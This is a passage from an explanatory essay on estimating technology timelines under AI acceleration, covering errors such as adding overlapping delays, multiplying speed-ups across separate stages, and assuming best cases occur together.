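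Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far technology as a whole is from maturity, either. To count the remaining generations, we would need to list a mature civilization's capabilities and the tools needed to reach each one. Some of those tools would depend on materials or effects nobody has discovered. A superintelligence might find a route that skips several generations, or learn that an apparently simple technology needs ten more.

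### Common errors in combining estimates

Adding delays that overlap makes the estimate too long. In the middle case for fusion, adding ten years of materials tests to the 12.5 years for licensing and construction would give 22.5 years. The correct total is 12.5 years, because engineers can do the tests during licensing and construction.

People also multiply speed-ups that apply to different steps. Suppose a project has four stages of a year each. AI makes the first ten times faster, the second three times and the third twice as fast, but can't speed up the fourth. Multiplying these gives a 60-fold speed-up, but the project would take about 1.9 years instead of 4, which is only about twice as fast.

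Best cases are also unlikely to happen together. The fast case for fusion requires six favourable results, counting the number of machines and the time to build each one separately. If each had a one in three chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about one in 700. The results aren't fully independent, since good robots would help with several steps, but the fast total is still much less likely than any single favourable result. Likewise, the slow total is much less likely than any single unfavourable result.

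Another mistake is to treat today's average as fixed, even though it includes avoidable delays. It is also a mistake to assume that a fast trend will continue. A robot industry that doubled every year for three years could still run short of chips or copper in the fourth.

Finally, people sometimes change what counts as finished partway through an estimate. They might count the ageing drug as finished when a regulator approves it on a surrogate endpoint, but fusion only when it supplies a fifth of the world's electricity.
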